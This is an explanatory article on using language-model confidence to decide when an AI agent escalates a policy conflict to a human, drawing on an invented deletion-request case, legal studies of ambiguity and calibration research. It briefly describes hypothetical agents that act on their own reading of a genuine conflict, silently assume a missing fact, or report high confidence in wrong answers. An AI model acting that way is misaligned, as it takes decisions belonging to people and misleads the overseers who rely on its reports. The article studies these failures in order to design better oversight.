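# Can a language model's confidence show when a conflict between rules needs a human decision?

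## When would an AI agent's confidence decide whether a human is asked?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by reading a mailbox, looking up an account or deleting a record, and works step by step until the task ends. Companies that deploy agents often give them written policies to follow. Sometimes two policies call for opposite actions in the same case, and someone has to make an interpretive judgment, a decision about what the rules require in that case. The company has to choose whether the agent or a human makes it.

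Engineers use the term "escalation" for handing a decision to a human, and one common design ties it to the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that tells the agent to escalate if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use a simpler rule, in which the agent estimates the probability p̂ that its answer is right and escalates when p̂ is below a threshold τ. They add that an agent makes this choice at every step, whether or not anyone designed it to, because each action it completes is also a decision not to ask. The escalation trigger consists of the measured signal and its threshold.

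An agent that asks a human when its confidence is low needs a confidence score that drops in the right cases. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers developed the methods for producing such scores almost entirely on single questions and answers. Whether the scores also drop when two rules conflict is a separate question. Most of the studies closest to it concern a single vague rule, and few concern a conflict.

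### One deletion request in three versions

Calder Heating is an invented company that installs and services boilers. Its retention policy requires staff to keep customer correspondence for seven years, and its privacy policy requires them to delete a customer's personal data on request. A customer asks the company to delete everything it holds about her, and the agent handling her request finds forty emails from three years ago about a faulty valve. The emails are both correspondence and personal data, so the agent cannot follow both policies.

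In the first, settled version, the privacy policy has a further clause. A deletion request prevails if the company holds correspondence only because the seven years have not run out. Calder has no other use for the emails, so the agent should delete them. Real organisations write similar clauses. The London School of Economics, in *Managing requests for data deletion*, tells its staff that they can delete data on request if they no longer need it and keep it only because its retention period has not ended.

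Under the second version's clause, staff keep the correspondence while the customer's service contract is open and delete it on request once the contract has ended. The agent can read the mailbox but not the contract database. Nothing is wrong with the rules, but the agent faces factual uncertainty, meaning doubt that a missing fact or document would remove.

In the third version, neither policy mentions the other and no clause ranks them. The agent has all the facts: the contract has ended and there is no dispute with the customer. Suppose also that the law permits either deleting or keeping the emails. One careful reader would delete them, reasoning that a request from a particular person outweighs a general housekeeping rule. Another would keep them, reasoning that a seven-year period means little if any customer can cut it short. Only this version is a genuine conflict, meaning one that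 informed readers with all the facts and documents would still resolve differently or could not resolve.

The supposition about the law matters a good deal. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to erase personal data on any of six grounds, with exceptions that include a legal obligation to keep the data and the need to establish or defend a legal claim. A statute requiring Calder to keep the emails would settle the case, as would the discovery that the customer was about to sue. A request may therefore have an answer even if it looks like a genuine conflict to someone who has only the two policies.

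People find this sorting hard too. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers that 764 organisations gave to privacy regulators across Europe. More than a dozen of the regulators reported trouble with the exceptions to that right. Some organisations applied exceptions automatically, without examining the individual request, and one applied its longest retention period to all of its data. The board recommends involving legal or compliance teams in any decision to refuse or postpone a deletion.

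About 70% of those organisations received fewer than ten deletion requests a year. A company with so few can show every request to a person, so it needs no trigger. A trigger matters at higher volumes, but the other conditions in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* rule help little there, because the rule would send every deletion to a human on the grounds that deletion is irreversible. A company that wants its agent to handle routine deletions has to relax the condition on irreversible actions and use the agent's confidence to decide which requests a human sees.

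The agent should act in the settled version, find out about the contract in the missing-fact version, and ask for a ruling in the genuine conflict. Under *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for work that people and agents share, an agent that declines to act attaches a reason, such as "insufficient_evidence" or "policy_conflict". These labels help only if the agent picks the right one. In all three versions, it might instead reply that the privacy policy requires deletion, cite the policy correctly, and report that it is 90% sure. In the missing-fact version, it might assume, without saying so, that the contract has ended.

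### How to obtain the four signals

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example text "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The agent produces its verdict on the forty emails this way, along with any remark about how sure it is.

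Stated confidence is the simplest signal to collect. The developer asks the model for it, and the model writes something like "Confidence: 0.78", which Wang and Zhang (2026) give as the typical form in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. The developer can also ask for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to one. For Calder, these might be 0.6 for deletion, 0.3 for retention and 0.1 for neither (like every figure given for Calder, these are invented). Wang and Zhang's main reservation is that the number may reflect a communication style the model learned in training. It can also shift with the wording of the prompt.

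The second signal, answer probability, is taken directly from the model's distribution over next words instead of from the model's own report. To classify the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin compare the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". For Calder, the prompt could end with "The company's policies require staff to", and the next-word probabilities might be: "delete" 0.66, "erase" 0.12, "keep" 0.13, "retain" 0.07, everything else 0.02. Since "erase" means the same as "delete" here, the probability of "delete" alone would understate the model's leaning. Together they give 0.78. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how token probabilities mix differences of wording with differences of meaning.

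Longer answers need one more step, because multiplying many probabilities gives a tiny number however sure the model is of each word. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which for an answer of m tokens is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71.

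Many commercial providers do not release answer probability, as Wang and Zhang note, and reasoning models do not support it, according to an error message quoted by users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Another practical drawback is that a reasoning model's answer probability depends heavily on where in the text the developer reads it, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and each new token depends on all the text before it. If the reasoning has just concluded that Calder should delete the emails, the word "delete" will probably get a probability close to one, even if the earlier reasoning was undecided.

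A developer can measure sample disagreement without access to the model's probabilities, by asking the model the same question n times and counting how often the most frequent answer appears. If eight of ten runs choose deletion, the agreement is 0.8. For one-word answers, this share estimates the answer probability, so a model that gives deletion a probability of 0.78 should choose it in roughly eight runs out of ten. When the model reasons before answering, each run can reason differently, so the count also reflects doubt that the probability of the final word would miss. The method only works if the model samples its words at random. If it always picks the most likely word, ten runs give much the same answer and the count doesn't measure its confidence.

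Free-text answers first need to be grouped by meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a method by Kuhn and colleagues in which a second model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The developer then computes entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all answers agree and, for two groups, reaches its maximum of 1 at an even split. An eight-to-two split gives 0.72.

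To measure cross-model disagreement, the developer gives the case to several models, once each, and compares their verdicts. If three of five models would delete the emails and two would keep them, the entropy is 0.97. Similarly, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, ask a panel of model interpreters whether a chatbot's behaviour complies with a rule and compute the entropy of the panel's judgments. They measure disagreement about how to read a given rule, not about which of two conflicting rules to follow.

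Here is how the signals might come out for Calder. All the figures are invented and show only what each signal looks like.

| Signal | Settled by a clause | Contract status missing | Genuine conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in deletion | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answer probability of deletion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sample disagreement (runs choosing deletion) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
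| Cross-model disagreement (models choosing deletion) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

No threshold on stated confidence could separate these cases. The other three signals set the settled version apart, but they barely distinguish a missing fact from a genuine conflict. The values in the last column could also be quite different. If training had left a model with a strong preference for privacy, it might put 0.97 on deletion in the genuine conflict and choose deletion in all ten runs. It would then be consistent because of its training, even though the policies were no clearer.

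### The two errors of a trigger

A missed conflict occurs when the agent acts on its own reading of a genuine conflict. If Calder's agent deletes the emails and the customer later disputes the valve repair, the company has lost its record of what it promised. If the agent keeps them, the company holds personal data that the customer asked it to remove, and she may complain to the regulator. The larger harm may build up over many requests. An agent that favours deletion once will probably favour it again, so deletion becomes the company's usual practice without anyone there having chosen it, and nothing prompts its managers to notice that the policies conflict.

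An escalation is needless when the agent asks a human to rule on a case that has no genuine conflict. In the settled version, a member of the legal team reads the clause and confirms its plain meaning. In the missing-fact version, the same person is asked for a legal opinion when checking the contract database would have been enough. Each needless escalation takes staff time and delays the reply, which European law normally requires within a month. Reviewers who see many easy cases in a row may also start approving them without reading. And an agent that always escalates, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe, never reduces the workload it was meant to take over. Frequent escalations can still be useful, since the CHAP protocol treats a high rate as a possible sign of unclear policies, missing tools or incomplete records.

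A higher threshold misses fewer conflicts but can escalate more cases that aren't conflicts. With the invented answer probabilities above, an agent with a threshold of 0.75 acts in all three versions and misses the conflict. At 0.85, it catches the conflict but also sends the missing-fact case to the legal team. At 0.80, it happens to escalate only the genuine conflict, but it then acts in the missing-fact version on a guess about the contract. The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other.

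*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets up a similar pair of errors, with one penalty for trusting a wrong classification and another for human review. Each moderation case in the study has a correct label, so trusting the model is an error only if its answer is wrong. Genuine conflicts have no such label, a difference that affects most of the evidence on confidence. If Calder's agent deleted the emails, it would be taking a decision that belonged to a person, even if the legal team would have ordered the same thing. Developers can tune a trigger to catch nearly every wrong answer on labelled cases and still not know how many conflicts it misses. To count those, they need cases that people have already examined and found to be genuine conflicts.

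## What makes a conflict between rules genuinely ambiguous?

Informed readers of a genuine conflict may disagree with one another, or each of them may be undecided. Legal scholars have studied both possibilities under the name of ambiguity, because judges can interpret a text differently once they find it ambiguous. They may look beyond its words, for instance to the records of how a statute came about, and they usually read an ambiguous insurance policy in the policyholder's favour. The scholars' experiments each test a single statute or contract, not a conflict between two rules, so they apply to Calder's retention and privacy policies only by analogy.

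### Doubt in one reader and disagreement among many

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, distinguish two senses in which a text can be ambiguous. A reader may be unsure what it means, or readers may disagree about what it means, even if each of them is sure. If one member of Calder's legal team is certain that the emails must be deleted and another is certain that they must be kept, the policies are ambiguous only in the second sense, and neither person would report a problem.

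A survey of nearly 1,000 law students tested whether the wording of the question affects judgments of ambiguity. The students read short statutes, each with a set of facts to apply it to. In one case, reproduced on the law blog Litigation and Trial, a federal statute sets a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant's LSD weighed 50 milligrams, but the blotter paper that held it brought the total to five grams, so the sentence depended on whether the paper counted. When the survey asked whether a statute was ambiguous, the students' answers depended heavily on which side they wanted to win. When it asked whether other people would agree about the meaning, that bias disappeared.

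In a reply collected on the blog, William Eskridge, a scholar of statutory interpretation, objected that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better", a word that invites people to state a preference. In another, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, pointed out that the students saw one clause in isolation. The judges who decided the real case also knew how the statute treated other drugs, which suggested that the paper's weight should count. Even so, by his account, every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice considered the statute ambiguous, and he was surprised that so many first-year students, who had less context, found it clear.

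The same researchers then studied how people judge what a text means, rather than whether it is ambiguous, in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011). They surveyed over 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. Each student stated a policy preference on a four-point scale, from strongly favouring the defendant to strongly favouring the other side. The student also had to set that preference aside and choose a reading on a similar scale. Depending on the version of this question, students judged which reading better fitted the ordinary meaning of the text, which one the drafters intended, or which one ordinary readers of English would think the better fit.

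One case involved a man who had sold a pornographic video of a girl under 18 and claimed not to have known her age. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such material, and the two sides disagreed about whether "knowingly" applied to the performer's age. Among students who gave their own view of the ordinary meaning, between 16% and 89% chose the defendant's reading, depending on whom they wanted to win. Among students who judged what ordinary readers would think, the share stayed between 57% and 63% regardless of whom they wanted to win.

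The effect was weaker elsewhere. With all the cases pooled, a one-step difference in preference went with a difference of 0.53 steps in the students' own reading, 0.48 in their view of the drafters' intent, and 0.21 in their view of what ordinary readers would think. In a case about false statements to the government, the figure for ordinary readers was still 0.32. The published version, *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013), claims only that asking about an ordinary reader helps to produce answers distinct from a person's own preferences. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a student who finds one reading obviously right may come to prefer that side.

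Asking about other readers therefore reduces the influence of preference, but the answers may still be inaccurate. The law students were guessing what ordinary people would think, and the survey had no sample of ordinary people to check those guesses against.

### Readers overestimate how many people agree with them

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) compared people's guesses about how many others would agree with them with how many actually did. False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. The researchers approached 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and gave each one of two insurance disputes. In one, workers developed a lung disease after inhaling contaminated sand, and the policy had a clause about injuries caused by "pollution". In the other, a dynamite blast shook and damaged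 a nearby house, and the clause was about "earth movement". Participants said whether the clause applied, how confident they were, and how many people out of 100 they thought would agree with them. The researchers gave the same cases to 64 judges at a conference, who also estimated how many judges would agree with them.

| Readers and clause | Said yes | Agreement they expected | Said no | Agreement they expected |
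|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | 45.0% | 60.5% | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | 40.0% | 67.4% | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | 12.1% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | 22.6% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The remaining participants could not decide. Judges expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree with them, whichever answer they gave. On earth movement, this estimate was almost exactly right for the majority but three times the actual figure for the minority. Both groups gave nearly the same estimate, so nobody could have told from it which group a judge was in.

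Preference for an outcome does not seem to explain the result. Half of the laypeople read a version in which a yes meant the insurer had to pay, and the other half read one in which a yes meant it did not. On pollution, 14 of 30 said yes in the first version and 13 of 30 in the second. Knowing about false consensus bias does not help much either. Solan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which psychologists explained the bias to students, who still showed it.

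Of the 60 laypeople who read the pollution case, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer, although the group had split almost evenly. Solan and colleagues conclude that disagreement among judges is better evidence of ambiguity than how confident any one judge is.

One reader's confidence is weak evidence that a text is clear, because people are confident about contested texts too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of readers feel confident about a clear text and 90% feel confident about a contested one. If a text is equally likely to be clear or contested, hearing from one confident reader raises the probability that it is clear from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose that 95% of readers give the same reading of a clear text, while readers of a contested text split evenly. Five readers who independently agree raise the probability to 93%. The size of the effect in real cases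 is unknown, since Solan and colleagues report no confidence ratings for clear texts to compare with those for the contested ones.

### Two ways to measure disagreement

An average rating can make disagreement look like uncertainty. Solan and colleagues describe a study by the linguists Coleman and Kay, who asked 67 people whether the characters in short stories had lied, on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly). In one story, a man phones his boss and pretends to be ill so that he can go to a match, then turns out to have food poisoning. 57% thought he had lied, 31% thought he had not, and only 12% were unsure, but the average rating was 4.61, close to the midpoint of 4.

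Entropy, the measure introduced earlier for repeated answers, also works for a group of readers. A second measure starts from the chance that two readers conflict. Suppose that a share p of the readers say yes and the rest say no. Pick two at random, allowing the same one to come up twice. The first says yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than one half. Doubling it gives the normalized conflict score,

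4p(1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use this score to compare written policies. An eight-to-two split has a conflict score of 0.64 and an entropy of 0.72, and a nine-to-one split has 0.36 and 0.47. For a single yes-or-no case, the two measures always put cases in the same order, so the choice between them matters little as long as the threshold suits the measure.

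Both measures can treat an undecided reader as someone who would say yes with probability 0.5. Let xₖ be the probability that reader k says yes, and let p now be the average of these probabilities across n readers. As Dong and colleagues show, the conflict score then splits exactly into two parts:

4p(1 − p) = (4/n) × Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²,

where s² is the variance of the xₖ, the average squared distance of the readers from p. The sum measures doubt within readers and is zero if everyone is certain. The variance term measures difference between readers and is zero if all of them hold the same view with the same degree of certainty. Here are three groups of ten:

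| Probability of saying yes | Within readers | Between readers | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The total is the same whether ten readers are all undecided or split into two confident camps of five. The difference matters for an escalation trigger. An agent like one of the undecided readers could report its doubt and escalate, but an agent like one of the confident readers would be certain. No threshold on its confidence would catch the conflict, so someone would have to ask a second reader.

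The judges' answers show both patterns. If we count "can't decide" as 0.5 and treat every yes or no as certain, the conflict score is 0.765 for the judges who read the pollution clause and 0.766 for those who read the earth-movement clause. Individual judges' doubt contributes 0.27 of the pollution score but only 0.06 of the earth-movement score. These figures are rough and probably understate the doubt, because many of the judges who answered yes or no were only moderately confident.

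A high score indicates a genuine conflict only if the readers have all the facts. Ten readers could also produce a score of 1 because they don't know whether a customer's contract has ended.

### Does a split mean that there is no right answer?

If ten informed readers divide evenly over Calder's emails, either the policies leave the matter open or five of the readers are wrong. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about which explanation is right in such cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart held that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they settle most cases but are indeterminate at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes a car, but it is less clear whether it excludes a toy car. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they haven't decided how to weigh their own aims in the cases they haven't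 foreseen. A judge has to choose in those cases. On Hart's view, Calder's conflict has no answer until someone with authority decides it.

Ronald Dworkin replied, in essays collected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), that law contains principles as well as rules. His main example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statutes on wills, taken literally, gave him the property, but New York's highest court refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that a judge in a hard case should look for the principles that best justify the settled law as a whole and decide by them. He imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could complete the search. Ordinary judges will often disagree about the result, but Dworkin took their disagreement as a sign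 that the question is difficult and held that one side could still be right.

Dworkin thought that if two rules conflict, one of them cannot be valid as it stands, and something beyond the two must determine which. A legal system might have a further rule for this, such as one that favors the later or more specific rule. Hart replied in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He argued that principles, like rules, sometimes fail to settle a case, so the judge must still make new law. He also denied that a rule must be invalid because it loses to another, since it can give way in one case and still govern the rest. If Calder's retention policy yielded only to deletion requests, for example, it would still govern all other cases.

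A company can decide what to escalate without settling this argument. Even if Calder's case has a right answer, an agent cannot show that it has found that answer while informed people still disagree. Dworkin's position is also more plausible for a legal system, which has a long record of past decisions to draw principles from, than for two short office policies. Still, his position gives a reason to check whether readers have searched thoroughly for an answer before calling a conflict genuinely ambiguous.

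*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides evidence that reading the rest of a contract can help settle a question the visible text doesn't explicitly answer. Tests of interpretation usually lack an answer key, because nobody can say for certain what a disputed text means. Arbel and Hoffman made one by taking real, signed contracts and hiding a term the parties had negotiated, typically one specifying what should happen if a certain event occurred. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the hidden term, then predicted what the term was. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

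The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general knowledge of how such deals work, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract, and the predictions changed accordingly when they rewrote contracts to support the opposite answer. The models were almost always right about commercially normal terms but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, which was still better than any group of people.

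A document that seems to leave a question open may contain enough evidence to answer it. For example, if Calder's policies on job applications and marketing lists both allow early deletion on request, the company would probably allow it for the valve emails too.

Arbel and Hoffman go further and argue that true gaps are rarer than lawyers suppose. Their experiment gives limited support for that, because the parties had already agreed on an answer for every gap in it. It doesn't show what happens when the people who wrote two policies never thought about the clash, and Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for parties who deliberately disagreed. The lower score on unusual terms is another reason for caution, because an agent might confidently apply the usual deletion rule at a company that had chosen an unusual one.

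### Whose readings count, and who can settle the matter

The same text can be more ambiguous to one group than to another. Among laypeople, 40% said the blast was earth movement and 40% said it was not, while 71% of the judges said it was not. Dong and colleagues measure ambiguity by disagreement and accept that their scores depend on the chosen readers and cases. They compare policies only when both stay the same.

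A company therefore has to decide whom to ask. Calder's employees can show whether staff are able to follow the policies as written, while its lawyers can better judge whether the law or another document settles the case. If the employees disagree but the lawyers agree because they know of a relevant statute, the conflict was never genuinely ambiguous. There is much stronger reason to call it ambiguous if the lawyers also disagree after seeing all the relevant material.

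Courts disagree about how much weight to give other readers' interpretations. Solan and colleagues contrast an Ohio court, which held in 1934 that conflicting decisions by other courts settle whether a clause is ambiguous, with a federal appeals court that rejected the same argument in 1992. The federal court was applying Ohio law and thought it had to judge the wording for itself. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that judges should consider one another's votes only if they share the relevant parts of a method of interpretation. On this view, a judge who goes strictly by the words of a statute learns little from a colleague who goes by its purpose. A follow-up post, *Trying to clarify the relevance of judicial disagreement*, discusses the opposing idea that reasonable disagreement about the method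 can itself make a text ambiguous. Calder could have the same problem if one reader follows the words "on request" and another asks what a seven-year period is for. Further study of the two policies would not resolve their disagreement, but an instruction about which method to use might.

Some people have the authority to settle a disagreement about what a text means, whether or not they read it better than anyone else. In 2007, a federal court in Kansas had to decide whether metal fragments in cattle feed counted as pollution under an insurance policy. Solan and colleagues report that the court knew that courts in other states read such clauses more narrowly. The Supreme Court of Illinois, for example, limited them to traditional environmental pollution. But the Kansas Supreme Court had already favoured the broad reading, and its decisions bound the federal court. The federal court therefore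 had an answer to apply, even though readers across the country still disagreed about similar wording.

The owner of a company's policies can do the same. Suppose Calder's head of compliance rules that a deletion request takes priority once the service contract has ended. The five readers who would have kept the emails may still think their reading was better, but all ten should now say that staff must delete them. The conflict score then falls from 1 to 0, even though the wording of the two policies hasn't changed. An informed reader now needs to see the ruling as well, so Calder has to put it where the agent will find it. The ruling may also leave similar cases open, such as a request to delete photographs of a faulty boiler that the manufacturer has asked to see.

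## How well does a model's confidence predict errors on questions with known answers?

Researchers have mostly studied model confidence on tasks with an answer key, such as trivia, mathematics and coding. These tasks don't involve vague rules or conflicts between rules. The results still matter for using confidence to trigger escalation to a human, because there is little reason to trust a confidence score on harder cases if it misses plain factual errors.

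### Calibration and ranking

Suppose Calder's agent answers 100 questions that staff can check, such as when a boiler was last serviced. It states 95% confidence in 80 of its answers and 70% in the other 20.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.30 |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. For example, if 80% of the answers are in a group with a gap of 0.15 and 20% are in a group with a gap of 0.30, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18. Most studies use about ten equal confidence bands, and the result depends partly on the number of bands.

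AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calder's agent gave 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 768 pairs and the two tie in 1,120, so the AUROC is (768 + 560) / 2,016, or about 0.66.

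Either score can be good while the other is poor. If a developer relabels 95% as 80% and 70% as 40%, the ECE drops to zero but the AUROC stays at 0.66, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a model that always reports its overall accuracy, which would be 72% here. Its calibration error is also zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

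A trigger depends mainly on ranking, since it only checks whether confidence is above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, Calder's agent escalates 20 answers, 12 of them wrong, and the error rate among the rest falls from 28% to 20%. After the relabelling, a threshold of 60% would escalate the same answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't show whether the percentages match how often answers are right. That is a fair objection if nobody has checked answers for setting the threshold. With checked answers, a developer can correct the percentages, but relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

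Some studies use the Brier score, which reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

### What early studies found

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers. The model reads a question with a proposed answer and classifies the answer as true or false. Its confidence is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, cite this work as early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of models trained to follow instructions is sometimes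 better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do when they say how sure they are. The average ECE was above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an early open model.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, made calibration worse. Before that training, GPT-4's answer probabilities had a calibration error of under one percentage point on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, according to Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. Few developers have published comparable figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model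 releases and found no calibration results.

### How current models perform

The best recent models do fairly well on multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 of them, kept them private so no model could have trained on them, and ran 15 models on them three times each. A model that guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

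A quarter of the questions asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these, so their confidence dropped when they lacked the necessary fact. The options still included a correct answer that the researchers had checked, and the models picked it more than 25% of the time.

Confidence predicts errors less well when a model is highly confident in nearly every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories how confident they were in answers they had found by working as agents. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence (98.4% on average), and 22 of them were wrong. It gave five answers with confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. Flagging answers below 90% confidence would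 have caught those four errors and missed the other 22. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more.

In other tests, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 13 models, many of them small, and over 17,000 decisions. Average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct decisions than for incorrect ones, and in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset it was higher for the incorrect ones. Leading models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six of them guess which answer came from a teenager. For five of the six, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher for wrong guesses. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so a threshold chosen for one model could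 lead another to escalate far too much or too little.

Overconfidence can depend more on the task than on the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares models that check text for false or unsupported statements. Among those the study calls decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. Two GPT-6 models in the comparison were clearly more overconfident than the rest. A company therefore learns little about its own agent from a good calibration score on someone else's questions.

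The results also depend on how and when the developer asks for confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance, before solving to 0.791 after. The improvement on factual recall was modest, perhaps because working through a problem can expose a calculation mistake but seldom a misremembered date.

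Agreement among repeated answers can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated confidence can. Matta and colleagues tested one reasoning model from the Qwen family on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.559 and the true-or-false method 0.596, while agreement among 16 answers reached 0.825. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods and also found that two based on agreement did best overall, though results varied by task.

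### Whether longer reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same underlying models. The reasoning models had better calibration scores in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published tables print identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, which may be a copying error, so the exact count calls for some caution.)

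Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but had a better ECE (0.209 vs. 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643). To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited another model's reasoning and asked the model for its confidence again. Removing the passages containing alternatives or reversals of earlier steps raised its ECE on trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.161, while removing the passage about its own confidence raised it only to 0.063.

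However, more reasoning does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found this when they made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose and ECE rose by much more.

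An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. This explains much of what Mei and colleagues found. A model that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error of 0.30 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 80% of the time, but in both cases its confidence can't show which answers to escalate. Extra reasoning that does not find the right answer may only add arguments for a wrong one. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, o3-mini's calibration error rose by seven percentage points between low and high effort, and Claude's by two. Accuracy on those questions was zero, so the whole increase came from higher confidence in wrong answers.

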